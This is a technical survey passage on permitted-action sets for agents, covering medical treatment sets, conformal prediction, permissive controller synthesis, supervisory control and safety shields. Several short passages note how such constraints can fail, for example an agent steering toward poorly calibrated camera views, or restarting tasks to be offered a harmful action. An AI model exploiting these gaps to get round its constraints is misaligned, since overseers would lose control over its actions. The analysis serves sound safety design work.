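The clinical test used records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs; 2,883 of them died in hospital. Tang and colleagues grouped similar readings of 48 measurements, taken every four hours, into 750 states. Each of the 25 actions combined one of five volumes of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was +100 for survival, −100 for death and 0 until then. In each state, the researchers removed any action that doctors had taken there fewer than five times.

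At a 5% margin, half the states had more than one permitted action. To estimate the value of the sets, Tang and colleagues spread 99% of the probability over the permitted actions and 1% over the rest, then applied two statistical methods that judge a policy from decisions other people made:

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| Single best action | 91.6 | 92.2 |
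| Choice from the 5% set | 84.3 | 89.7 |

The doctors' own decisions scored 73.1. With the set, the score is about 8% lower by one method and 3% lower by the other. Both figures describe a mixture of choices, so neither tests the worst-case bound.

The absolute values are hard to believe. Without discounting, a return of 92 means about 4% of patients die, compared with nearly 14% in the records. Better dosing alone is unlikely to reduce deaths that much. Tang and colleagues rely little on these estimates and focus on whether the sets make clinical sense.

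The learned sets tend to group similar doses together, but they also treat very high doses of both fluid and vasopressors as equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues, one of whom treats sepsis patients, suggest that some patients are so ill that the highest doses and no treatment lead to similar outcomes. The records could also be misleading. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes the state in a treatment problem as an imperfect record of the patient's condition. If doctors give the highest doses to patients who are sicker than their recorded state suggests, a useful treatment will look no better than none. A set containing both extremes is helpful only if whoever chooses from it has information about the patient that the model lacks.

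Healthier states had more permitted actions than sicker ones, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment matters less for a stable patient. The reward scale alone would produce the same pattern. The reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, so a patient with a 96% chance of survival has a value of 92, and a 5% margin allows that chance to fall by up to 2.3 percentage points. For a patient with a 55% chance, the value is 10 and the same margin allows a fall of only a quarter of a point. Below 50% the value is negative, so a proportional margin is meaningless and the algorithm permits only the best action. If death had counted as 0, the margin for the patient with a 55% chance would have been 2.75 points.

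### A margin chosen by testing people

No doctor chose from these sets. Straitouri and colleagues ran the most direct test of people making a series of choices from a computed set. Their participants played 16,000 games in which a wildfire spread across a 10 × 10 map. Each turn, the fire spread at random to neighbouring tiles, and the player could put out one burning tile. Each tile that caught fire gave a reward of −1.

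The AI agent that scored the tiles was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Before applying the margin, the system raised every score except the highest by a small random amount. Each participant played ten games under various margins, for a total of 400 games at each margin.

The reward counts losses, so the gains at the best margin roughly equal the reductions in the number of tiles that caught fire, at 29.65% compared with people without support and 2.31% compared with the network alone. The advantage over the network was statistically significant for margins between 0.08 and 0.12 (p = 0.01). However, Straitouri and colleagues chose the best margin using the same games in which they measured its advantage, so 2.31% is probably a slight overestimate.

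The study chose the margin by trial rather than deriving it from a bound on value. The two ends of the scale are the network alone and the player alone, so the best margin can't do worse on average than either. To find it with fewer games, Straitouri and colleagues designed a search that tests the midpoint of each interval of margins, drops the intervals that do clearly worse than the best, and halves the rest. Its guarantee requires a limit on how fast performance can change with the margin. The random boost provides such a limit, but at a discount factor of 0.99 the proven limit is about 1.6 million times the largest reward per step. In the experiment, the search used a limit of 150 instead and found the best margin.

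The same margin applied in every state, and Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that a toy game may not represent real decisions.

### Nearly as good, or not yet ruled out

The near-greedy rule treats estimated values as if they were correct. Other methods start from the error in the estimates and permit every action that the data cannot distinguish from a reference action. Marrero (2022), in *Simulation-Based Sets of Similar-Performing Actions in Finite Markov Decision Process Models*, did this for high blood pressure, with an American clinical guideline as the reference. If $g$ is the guideline's treatment, the set contains every treatment $a$ with

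$$|\hat Q(s,g) - \hat Q(s,a)| \le d\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2(s,g) + \hat\sigma^2(s,a)}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of simulated outcomes, $\hat\sigma^2$ is their variance, and $d$ comes from the 5% significance level, adjusted for multiple comparisons.

The 21 possible treatments ranged from no drugs to five, with each drug at half or standard dose. For a 40-year-old with slightly raised blood pressure, the guideline recommends no drugs, while the treatment sets contained two to five options over ten years. Patients at higher risk had fewer options.

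Whether a treatment counts as "not significantly different" depends on the number of simulations, $N$, which Marrero could choose. Running four times as many simulations halves the permitted difference, and with unlimited simulations only exact ties would remain. The extra simulations add no information about patients, because they all come from the same model. The test is also two-sided, so it excludes a treatment that does significantly *better* than the guideline's.

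With patient records instead of simulations, the width of the set does reflect how much anyone knows. The rule of Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues, which compares upper confidence bounds with the highest lower bound, is an example. Suppose three treatments cure 80%, 70% and 40% of patients, and the recorded rates happen to match. With standard 95% intervals, the rule gives:

| Patients per treatment | Highest lower bound | Upper bound of the 70% treatment | Upper bound of the 40% treatment | Permitted |
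|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 98% | 70% | All three |
| 25 | 64% | 88% | 59% | 80% and 70% |
| 100 | 72% | 79% | 50% | 80% and 70% |
| 400 | 76% | 74% | 45% | 80% only |

A 5% margin on the true cure rates would permit only the best treatment in every row. With ten patients per treatment, the statistical rule also permits one that works half as often as the best. A treatment nobody has tried could have any cure rate from 0 to 100%, so the rule always permits it, even if doctors avoided it because they knew it was dangerous. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues exclude this case from their formal results by assuming that every patient had some chance of receiving every treatment.

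The set therefore permits the most actions in the states about which least is known. Tang and colleagues remove rare actions, which has the opposite effect because it forbids whatever doctors seldom did, including treatments that might have worked.

A large set is useful to a doctor because it means the data do not settle the question. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues studied a trauma application with 32,480 training records, in which the only decision was whether to give a patient a massive transfusion. Their preferred method permitted both answers in 15% of test cases, leaving the decision to the doctor. The method's estimated value was close to that of the doctors' own decisions, so it is useful for flagging doubtful cases but has not been shown to improve outcomes.

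Sets can also become too large to be useful. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, report an image classifier whose sets contained more than 15 of 100 possible labels for a fifth of the images. They first pass the cases that suit the human expert to that expert, then build sets only for the rest.

An AI agent constrained by such a set would have the most freedom in unfamiliar situations, and nobody better informed would be there to choose. A designer could instead have the agent stop and ask a person when the set is large.

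### What a coverage guarantee covers

Conformal prediction turns a model's guesses into sets with a stated error rate. It measures how badly the model scores the correct answer on held-out examples and uses those measurements to choose a cut-off. For each new case, the set includes every answer that scores no worse than the cut-off. If 90% of the correct held-out answers meet the cut-off, about nine in ten new sets will contain the correct answer, provided that new cases resemble the held-out ones.

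Medical records don't show which treatment would have been best for a patient, because they contain only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues therefore train a separate policy to guess the best treatment and use its guesses as the correct answers. Each treatment's score is its estimated shortfall against the best alternative. Wrong guesses can make the cut-off for this score too strict, so the researchers replace a fraction $r$ of the guesses with random treatments, which widens the sets. They prove that coverage holds once $r$ is large enough, but the required $r$ depends on unknown quantities, so no particular value below 1 is guaranteed to be enough.

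Writing $A^*(x)$ for the set of best treatments for a patient $x$, the guarantee they aim for is

$$\Pr\big(A^*(X) \cap C(X) \ne \emptyset\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The set contains at least one best treatment for at least a share $1-\alpha$ of patients. It may also contain any number of harmful treatments, and a set that always permits every treatment has perfect coverage.

In a simulation with four treatments, the size of the conformal sets depended on the policy they were built from. One poor policy recommended a best treatment for only 35% of patients. The sets built from it included a best treatment for 100% of patients, but they held 3.45 treatments on average. Sets built from a good policy included a best treatment for 97% of patients and held 1.49 treatments on average. The size of the confidence-bound sets also depended on the statistical model used. On the same data, they averaged 2.64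 treatments with a regression forest and 1.62 with a linear model.

The 90% is also an average over patients, so it can hold even if the sets cover all the common cases and none of a rare group that makes up a tenth of the total. The confidence-bound method guarantees coverage for each type of patient separately, if its bounds are valid. Neither guarantee extends to a series of decisions. If each of ten successive sets contains the best action with probability 0.9 and the misses are independent, the chance that all ten contain it is about 35%.

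Excluding harmful actions with a stated probability would require calibrating on examples of harmful actions, or applying the coverage guarantee to something other than the best action.

### Covering the state instead of the action

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to the agent's estimate of its state. The example is an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. From each image, a neural network predicts a set of possible positions and headings that should contain the true position and heading with, say, 95% probability. A shield permits an action only if it would be acceptable in every state in that set.

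Suppose an aircraft left of the line may go straight or right, one on the line may go left, straight or right, and one right of the line may go straight or left. If the image suggests the aircraft could be left of the line or on it, the shield permits going straight or right. If it could be in any of the three positions, the shield permits only going straight. Uncertainty now removes actions instead of adding them, and every permitted action is acceptable in the true state whenever the predicted set contains that state.

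The shield can block too many actions, sometimes leaving none. Scarbro and colleagues trained the network on images from a simulated wheeled robot and divided the robot's safe positions and headings into 15 states, with three possible actions. They then calculated the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and succeeding over up to 30 steps. At 95% coverage, the robot succeeded more often than with an ordinary shield, which trusted the network's single best guess. At 99% and 99.5%, it failed less often than with the ordinary shield but also succeeded less often, because it was very likely to get stuck. Failures fell partly because some runs had already stopped. A real system would need a fallback for when no action is permitted, such as taking another picture, halting or alerting an operator.

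The safety guarantee remains unproven. Coverage holds for images like those used in calibration, but the shield changes which actions the agent takes and so which images it sees. Scarbro and colleagues propose collecting new calibration data with the shield in place and repeating the process. They leave to future work whether this would establish the guarantee. An agent that seeks out places where its camera works badly could lower the coverage using only permitted actions.

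## Controllers that forbid as little as possible

Milani Fard and Pineau counted permitted actions, which gives a redundant action the same weight as an essential one. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues instead have the designer set a penalty for forbidding each action, based on how bad it would be to lose it. The designer also states what the controller must guarantee. An optimiser then looks for the sets of permitted actions that keep the guarantee with the lowest total penalty.

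These controllers leave choices open so that a robot or server can adapt while it is running. If an action it relies on becomes unavailable, or an operator adds a constraint, the controller can switch to another permitted action, and the guarantee still holds without new calculations.

### A guarantee against any opponent

The model is a game between the controller and its environment. Each state belongs to one of the two players, who picks the action there, and chance determines the next state. A Markov decision process is the special case with only one player. The guarantee, or property, limits either the probability of reaching certain target states or an expected total, such as time or profit.

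A multi-strategy restricts only the controller, and it is sound only if every strategy that complies with it satisfies the property whatever the environment does. In one example, a robot has to reach a goal in at most five moves on average while a second robot gets in its way. Going south first takes 3.5 moves on average and going east first takes 5, so the multi-strategy permits both and forbids only a later move back north. The permitted actions depend only on the current state, whereas in some shields they also depend on what happened before.

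Milani Fard and Pineau's bound holds in every state, but this property applies only to the whole run from its start. For example, suppose the disk agent must keep the backups intact until a nightly copy with a probability of at least 0.98. Once the backups are gone, no restriction can make the copy succeed. Forbidding actions would only add penalties, so the optimal multi-strategy permits every action from then on. A designer who wants restrictions to continue after a failure has to write them into the property.

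### Static and dynamic penalties

Let $\psi(s,a) \ge 0$ be the penalty for forbidding action $a$ in state $s$. The local penalty of a state adds up the penalties of everything forbidden there:

$$\ell(s) = \sum_{a \notin C(s)} \psi(s,a)$$

The static penalty is $\sum_s \ell(s)$, the sum of the local penalties over all the controller's states. If every $\psi(s,a)$ is 1, minimising this penalty is the same as maximising the number of permitted actions. The dynamic penalty is the expected total of the local penalties along a run, in the worst case over compliant strategies and environments. Unlike the static penalty, it measures only the prohibitions the agent runs into.

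The lowest static and dynamic penalties can differ greatly. In a model with 8,841 states that assigns software services to virtual machines, they are 1 and 0.001. In a model of agents forming teams, they are 264 and 0.890. The dynamic penalty can also be infinite if a run can keep returning to a state where an action is forbidden.

Dynamic penalties suit a designer who cares about everyday flexibility, but they give little protection to emergency actions. If an emergency arises in one run in 1,000, forbidding an action with a weight of 1 in that state adds only 0.001 to the total penalty. The designer would have to multiply the action's weight by 1,000 to protect it as well as an action available in every run. Static penalties give rare states too much importance, because a state that almost never occurs counts as much as one that occurs every day.

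### Which action survives

Suppose the disk agent must finish its work within 60 minutes. It first decides which files can be deleted, either by checking their dates (5 minutes) or by asking the owner (30 minutes). It then compresses the logs, using either a quick format (15 minutes) or one of three slow formats (35, 40 and 45 minutes). If every action is permitted, the work can take up to 75 minutes, so the optimiser has to forbid at least one action.

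| Forbidden | Longest time | Penalty if every weight is 1 | Penalty if the question has weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| The question to the owner | 50 minutes | 1 | 5 |
| The three slow formats | 45 minutes | 3 | 3 |

Forbidding only two of the slow formats isn't enough, because the question and the fastest slow format together take 65 minutes. With equal weights, the optimiser forbids the question, since that takes one prohibition rather than three. With a weight of 5 on the question, it forbids the three slow formats instead and permits the question. Any weight above 3 would have the same effect.

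Asking the question is the agent's only way to learn which files matter, while the slow formats are nearly interchangeable. Only the weight represents this difference in the model, so someone has to set the weight and revise it when the list of actions changes. With six slow formats instead of three, for example, a weight of 5 would no longer keep the question permitted.

Dräger and colleagues say that penalties should reflect the relative importance of the actions, but their absolute values need not mean anything. In their studies, they chose the weights by hand. For a phone application that fetches stock prices, they gave higher weights to the two most efficient data sources. For a sensor network, they made each weight inversely proportional to the energy the action uses. The optimiser proves that no other sound sets have a lower penalty, but this proof is useful only if the weights are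 sensible.

A weight also cannot make the optimiser forbid a harmful action. Suppose the agent could delete the backups in one minute instead of compressing the logs. This respects the time limit, so every optimal solution permits it if its weight is above zero. If its weight is zero, the total penalty is the same whether or not it is permitted. Penalties are never negative, so forbidding an action that the property allows never lowers the total. Adjusting the weights can therefore reduce over-blocking, but preventing a harmful action requires a property that rules it out.

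### The optimisation problem

The encoding is a mixed-integer program like Milani Fard and Pineau's, with the same variables $x(s,a)$ for permissions and $V(s)$ for worst-case values. For a property that requires an expected total of at least $b$ from the starting state $s_0$, with static penalties, the program is

$$\min_{V,x}\; \sum_{s,a} \psi(s,a)\,(1-x(s,a)) \;-\; V(s_0)$$

subject to

$$V(s_0) \ge b, \qquad \sum_a x(s,a) \ge 1 \qquad \text{for every controller state } s,$$

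$$V(s) \le \bar R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')V(s') + (1-x(s,a)) \qquad \text{for every controller state } s \text{ and action } a,$$

$$V(s) \le \bar R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')V(s') \qquad \text{for every environment state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

The last line is new and covers the environment's actions, which the controller cannot forbid. Before solving, one rescales the values and penalties so that every value is below 1 and every non-zero penalty is at least 1. Adding 1 is then enough to disable a constraint, and $V(s_0)$ in the objective only breaks ties.

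Without discounting, if an agent can wait in a state for no reward, the constraint for waiting is $V(s) \le V(s)$, which any number satisfies, so the solver could assign a high guaranteed value to an agent that may wait forever. Dräger and colleagues prevent this by adding variables that rank the states. Wherever the guaranteed value is positive, each permitted action must either earn a reward or have some chance of leading to a better-ranked state, so the agent cannot avoid the reward indefinitely.

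For dynamic penalties, the program keeps these constraints and minimises $z(s_0)$ instead, where $z(s)$ is the expected penalty from state $s$ onwards. For every action permitted in a controller state $s$, $z(s)$ must be at least $\ell(s)$ plus the average $z$ of the next state.

Solvers find increasingly permissive solutions, each of them sound. An operator who needs an answer quickly can stop the solver early and still have the guarantee, though the controller may forbid more actions than necessary.

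Finding the optimum is hard in principle. Milani Fard and Pineau suspected that their version of the problem was NP-complete, and Dräger and colleagues prove that theirs is, with either kind of penalty. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, where the task is to pack items worth at least $V$ without exceeding a total weight $W$. For each item, they construct a state in which the agent can either collect the item's value or stall forever. Forbidding the stalling corresponds to packing the item, because it secures the item's value and incurs a penalty equal to its weight.

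### Drawing the set at random

A multi-strategy can also draw the permitted set at random each time the agent reaches a state, and the agent then chooses freely from that set. Suppose half of the draws let a robot go either east or south, 30% allow only south, and the other 20% allow only east. The robot then goes south between 30% and 80% of the time, depending on what it does when it has the choice.

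Random sets can be more permissive than any fixed set. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, the average reward must be at least 0.5, and forbidding the second action has a penalty of 1. A fixed set has to forbid the second action, but a random set can permit both actions half the time and only the first otherwise. Even an agent that always takes the worse permitted action then averages a reward of 0.5, and the average penalty is 0.5 instead of 1.

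Dräger and colleagues prove that two sets per state are always enough, and that with static penalties one can be a subset of the other. In each state, the agent can then always take some actions and can take others only part of the time.

Sometimes no best random set exists. If an agent can either wait or finish a task, permitting both lets it wait forever. Forbidding the wait with any probability above zero forces it to finish eventually, and the static penalty shrinks with that probability, so a smaller probability above zero is always better. But the property sets no time limit, so if the set forbids waiting with probability 1/1,000 at each step, an agent that waits whenever it can will take 1,000 steps on average to finish.

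Random sets are also harder to compute. The problem is still NP-hard, and the known upper bound is PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory but possibly only after a very long time. In practice, Dräger and colleagues restrict the probabilities to multiples of $1/M$, such as hundredths, and convert the problem into one with fixed sets on a larger model.

Using a random set to constrain an AI agent has a weakness, because the set sometimes includes the action that the designer wanted to limit. The guarantee covers repeated attempts only if the model includes them. Suppose each draw offers a harmful action 1% of the time, and the agent can restart its task in a way the model leaves out. The agent then has a 63% chance of being offered the harmful action at least once in 100 restarts.

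The September 2026 paper *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* limits the probabilities of actions directly, for example by letting a maintenance robot take a risky path only with probability below one half. It uses a certificate that assigns a number to each state and requires that the agent's choices never raise this number on average. A certificate that assigns 1 to every state permits every action but gives no assurance of safety.

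### How it performed

Dräger and colleagues tested fixed sets on six kinds of model. The table shows the largest version of each, with both limits they tried for the electricity grid. It lists times in seconds for a single strategy and for optimal sets. Penalties are not comparable between rows because the weights and the kind of penalty differ.

| Model | States | Required guarantee | Penalty | Single strategy | Optimal sets |
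|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud deployment | 34,953 | Preferred machines, probability at least 0.999 | 0.01 (dynamic) | 0.10 | 4.73 |
| Phone application | 23,137 | Expected response time at most 10,000 | 0.0013 (static) | 0.93 | 47.62 |
| Electricity grid | 62,245 | Probability of deviating at most 0.1 | 52 (static) | 5.64 | 19.40 |
| Electricity grid | 62,245 | Probability of deviating at most 0.01 | 186 (static) | 0.04 | 12.27 |
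| Investor | 21,593 | Expected profit at least 8.99 | 1 (static) | 2.20 | 208.95 |
| Team formation | 96,666 | Task done, probability at least 0.9999 | 0.890 (dynamic) | 0.83 | 3.84 |
| Sensor network | 1,240 | Preferred choice, probability at least 0.9999 | 2 (static) | 0.05 | 1.65 |

The number of states doesn't predict the running time well. The investor model took more than 50 times as long as the team model, although it has less than a quarter as many states. These times are for the commercial solver Gurobi. Another commercial solver, CPLEX, found no optimum for the investor model within five minutes and sometimes reported a solution as optimal when it wasn't.

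Of these models, the electricity grid comes closest to the case of an agent with its own goal. Households are supposed to wait a random time before using power at busy hours, but a selfish household gains by ignoring the rule. The multi-strategy restricts that household just enough to keep the probability of deviation below the limit. Making the limit ten times stricter raised the penalty about three and a half times. The investor needs only one restriction. It must buy shares immediately, but can then act freely and still make 90% of the best expected profit.

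Random sets lowered the static penalty from 2 to 0.38 in the sensor network and from 19.13 to 9.12 in a small version of the phone application, but did not lower it in the investor model. The conversion roughly tripled the number of states in most models. Nearly all the searches hit a five-minute limit, so lower penalties may be possible.

All these guarantees assume that the transition probabilities are exactly right. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) gives each probability a range and requires the property to hold for every value within it. The method handles models with hundreds of thousands of states. It maximises the number of permitted state-action pairs, so every permission again counts equally.

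### Sets that a person can read

Handwritten rules for an agent's tool calls are usually short enough to read, but a computed multi-strategy is a table with one row per state, and people can't check a table with 593,089 rows by eye. A decision tree shortens the table by using a series of tests on the state, such as whether the temperature is at most 19, that lead to a leaf listing the permitted actions. Trees often repeat the same tests in different branches.

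Binary decision diagrams avoid this repetition by merging identical parts, but they usually split every number into bits. Testing whether a temperature is at most 19 then takes at least five questions, none of which means much to a reader. In *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) combine these diagrams with decision trees. They take whole questions from a decision tree, arrange them in a fixed order, and merge identical parts. They then try other orders and remove branches that contradict themselves, such as one where $x$ is above 2 but not above 0.

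Across 25 controllers, the new diagrams were on average 77% smaller than diagrams over bits and 16% smaller than decision trees. Only six of these controllers permit more than one action in some states. The table gives the number of questions in each representation of those six.

| Controller | States | Diagram over bits | Decision tree | Predicate diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10rooms | 26,244 | 1,102 | 8,648 | 344 |
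| cartpole | 271 | 197 | 126 | 126 |
| cruise-latest | 295,615 | 2,115 | 493 | 476 |
| dcdc | 593,089 | 814 | 135 | 135 |
| helicopter | 280,539 | 3,348 | 3,169 | 3,158 |
| traffic_30m | 16,639,662 | 4,522 | 6,286 | 2,350 |

For four of the six, the predicate diagram is less than 4% smaller than the tree, and most of the compression comes from choosing sensible questions. An engineer could review the 135 questions for dcdc in an afternoon, but could hardly do the same with the 3,158 for helicopter. These counts exclude the part of the diagram that represents the permitted sets, which adds another 2,639 nodes for cartpole.

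Part of the saving carries a risk, because the diagram may return anything for states that are missing from the table. These states are usually missing because they cannot occur in the model. If the real system reaches one anyway, the agent receives a permitted set that nobody has verified. A separate check for missing states would prevent this.

A description of a policy can be much shorter if it keeps only one permitted action per state. In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021) use sets of actions to find short descriptions of a trained agent's policy. They treat every action with at least 90% of the best action's probability as equally good. They then adapt CN2, a standard rule-learning algorithm, to accept any of these actions as a correct answer.

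The first test was a 20 × 20 grid in which the agent walks to the top right corner and should avoid a muddy patch near the middle. Away from the mud, going up and going right are equally good in most cells. The rule "go right unless you are in the last column" covers 380 cells and, ignoring the mud, is correct in all of them. If the data listed one randomly chosen best action per cell, the rule would look correct in only about 200 of the 380, and the algorithm would search for more rules to explain the rest. When the data listed the set of best actions for each cell, the algorithm needed two rules: go right, and in the last column go up.

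Those two rules lead straight through the mud. Coppens and colleagues therefore run the original agent, note where its actions differ from those the rules prescribe, and learn additional rules from those cases. On the grid, this produced seven rules that avoid the mud. For an agent that plays a version of the video game Super Mario, the first pass produced ten rules, but following them meant jumping too often to finish the level. The refined rules scored about as well as the original agent over 50 games, but they were longer and harder to read.

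Short rules like these can explain what an agent usually does, but they are less useful for inspecting a constraint. The first pass left out the mud, the one place on the grid where a wrong move is harmful. Even the refined rules give only one action for each state, so a reader can't tell what else the agent is allowed to do.

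## Shields for outcomes that must never happen

In the earlier two-state example, joining two acceptable sets produced an unacceptable one. This can't happen when the requirement is that some outcome must never occur, because there is no margin to divide between the states. A single set-valued policy then blocks every course of action that could lead to that outcome and allows all others. Control engineers worked out the first version of this result in the 1980s.

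### Events that a supervisor can disable

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) models factories and computer networks as systems that change through sudden events, such as a finished job or the arrival of a data packet. It describes a system by the sequences of events that can occur in it and ignores their exact times. One example is a machine that starts work and then either finishes or breaks down. If it breaks down, it can start again after a repair.

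A supervisor watches a system's events and can disable some of them. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) calls these events "controllable". The others are "uncontrollable" and may occur whenever the system's state allows them. Starting a machine would usually be controllable and a breakdown uncontrollable. If the machine must never break down at night, when nobody can repair it, the supervisor has to stop it from starting any job that could run into the night.

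Let $L$ contain all the sequences that can occur, and let $M$ contain the sequences a designer wants to permit, along with all their beginnings. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) gives the standard condition, called controllability, which for such an $M$ reads

$$M\,\Sigma_{uc} \cap L \subseteq M$$

where $\Sigma_{uc}$ is the set of uncontrollable events. If an uncontrollable event can follow a permitted sequence, the longer sequence must be permitted too.

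Disabling every controllable event often satisfies the specification, but then the machine never starts. The theory therefore looks for the supervisor that disables as little as possible. There is only one, because any union of controllable sets of legal sequences is also controllable. Each sequence in the union belongs to one of the sets, and that set already contains whatever an uncontrollable event could add. The union of all such sets is therefore the largest controllable set. Wonham and Ramadge's *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* shows how to compute this set by starting with everything the specification allows and repeatedly applying an operation that shrinks the set until it stops changing. For systems with finitely many states, this takes a finite number of steps.

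The argument fails when the supervisor can't observe every event. Suppose a colleague might move important files into the cache folder, and the disk agent might then clear the cache. The supervisor can lock the folder against the colleague or forbid the agent to clear it, but it can't see whether the colleague has moved anything. Permitting both events is unsafe. Either restriction alone is enough to protect the files, and neither is less restrictive than the other. A supervisor that could see the colleague's actions would permit both events at first and forbid the clearing only after a move. Wonham and colleagues report that under partial observation a unique least restrictive supervisor need not exist, and that settling for a maximal one is of little help because a designer usually doesn't know which one the method will find.

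### Computing a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought a similar construction to learning agents. They start from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows", and a simplified model of the environment. They then treat the problem as a game in which the environment may do anything the model allows, and compute the states from which the agent can avoid the bad outcome for certain. For a Markov decision process, the computation amounts to this:

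1. Start with all states that are not bad.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead outside the remaining states.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

Call the states that remain $W$. The permitted set in each of them is

$$C(s) = \{a \in A(s) : s' \in W \text{ whenever } T(s,a,s') > 0\}$$

Suppose a cleaning robot is on a landing at the top of a staircase. It can be near the stairs or far from them, and moving slowly or quickly. Its brakes sometimes slip on a wet floor.

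| State | Action | Possible next states | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far, slow | Wait | Far, slow | Yes |
| Far, slow | Go forward | Near, slow | Yes |
| Far, slow | Speed up | Far, fast | No |
| Far, fast | Brake | Near, slow; near, fast | State removed |
| Far, fast | Keep going | Near, fast | State removed |
| Near, slow | Turn back | Far, slow | Yes |
| Near, slow | Go forward | Fallen | No |
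| Near, fast | Brake or keep going | Fallen | State removed |

The fifth state, "fallen", is the bad one. The first round removes "near, fast", because the robot falls whatever it does there. The second removes "far, fast", because even braking there could leave the robot near the stairs at full speed. The third removes nothing, because a slow robot can always stay in the slow states. So $W$ contains only "far, slow" and "near, slow".

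Speeding up while far from the stairs does no immediate harm, and the robot could still brake successfully. But once it is moving fast, no later choice can guarantee that it won't fall, so the shield has to intervene two steps before the accident.

### Why checking one step at a time is enough

For any run that starts in $W$, the shield gives two guarantees:

- *Safety*: no agent can reach a bad state through the shield, however it chooses its actions.
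- *Permissiveness*: a policy that would never have reached a bad state passes through unchanged.

The shield is safe because a permitted action always leads to another state in $W$, where at least one action is again permitted. This holds at every step, whichever permitted actions the agent picks. The shield is permissive because it blocks only actions that have some chance of leaving $W$, and outside $W$ no policy can rule out the bad outcome. Any policy that takes a blocked action therefore risks the bad outcome, so the shield never interferes with a policy that is free of that risk.

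If no step carries any risk, the whole sequence carries none, so the designer can freely combine choices made in different states.

The step-by-step check works only because $W$ already accounts for the future. A shield that checked only whether the next state is bad would let the robot speed up and keep going, and would first intervene near the stairs, when no action could save it.

Both guarantees depend on the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that any action their shield blocks would be dangerous in at least one environment that fits the model, but that may not be the real environment. A coarse model therefore leads to over-blocking, even though the shield is as permissive as the model allows. In their example, a hot-water tank holds 100 litres, its valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and the model puts the inflow at between 1 and 2 litres per second. The shield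 forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at full inflow with no outflow could then fill it. If the pump never delivered more than 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 96 litres would be harmless, but the shield would still forbid it.

A permitted set can also depend on the past. In the tank example, whether the agent may close the valve depends on how long the valve has been open. The shield tracks this by adding the relevant history to the state, and the resulting game has 602 states.

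### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on small simulations, and the computation times they report are all two seconds or less per shield. In a 9 × 9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. In a 15 × 9 grid, it also had to avoid a moving opponent. Only the unshielded robots ended up with negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. A simulated car learning to drive round a block never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training.

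What the agent learned from blocked actions affected the route it found. One version of the shield took a ranking of up to three actions from the agent and executed the highest-ranked safe one. In the larger grid, only the agent that used this version without a penalty for blocked proposals found the shortest route. Agents that proposed one action at a time or received penalties settled on a worse path.

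In the video game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing before it had rescued any divers. The agent broke neither rule, and its score stayed about the same. The agent saw only the screen images, but the shield read depth, oxygen and divers directly from the simulator. A robot's shield would have to get such facts from sensors, which can be wrong.

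### Performance in the long run

Engineers often assume that a shield makes an agent safer at the expense of its task. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not lower the performance the agent eventually reaches. They study safety filters, which do the same job as shields but work directly on systems such as robots, whose positions and speeds vary continuously. They define a perfect filter $\phi$ by two conditions that hold in every state of $W$:

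$$\phi(s,a) \in C(s) \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \text{ for every } a \in C(s)$$

The filter turns every proposal into a permitted action and leaves permitted actions alone. The proof then treats the filter as part of the environment. An agent that chooses among all actions in this altered environment has exactly the same outcomes available as an agent that chooses only among permitted actions in the original one:

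$$\max_{a \in A(s)} Q(s,\phi(s,a)) = \max_{a \in C(s)} Q(s,a)$$

So both problems have the same best value, and an agent that gets within $\varepsilon$ of it in training is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's value when it runs behind the same filter. The filtered environment is itself an ordinary decision problem, so any learning method that converges on such problems also converges on this one.

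The theorem assumes that

- $W$ is not empty and every training run starts in it;
- the transition probabilities, the rewards and the filter do not change over time;
- rewards are bounded;
- a perfect filter exists;
- the learning method still explores enough when the filter is in place.

The theorem guarantees only that training with the filter finds the best *safe* policy, which may be much worse than the best policy overall. If the cleaning robot's reward is the floor area it covers per minute, the robot loses whatever reward it could have gained by going fast, and training finds the best slow way of cleaning. The theorem gives no bound on how long training takes.

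Removing the filter later removes the guarantee, and the agent may then be more dangerous than one trained without a filter. During training, proposing a blocked action has the same consequences as proposing the action that replaces it, so the agent has no reason to stop proposing blocked actions. Alshiekh and colleagues give the same warning about their shields.

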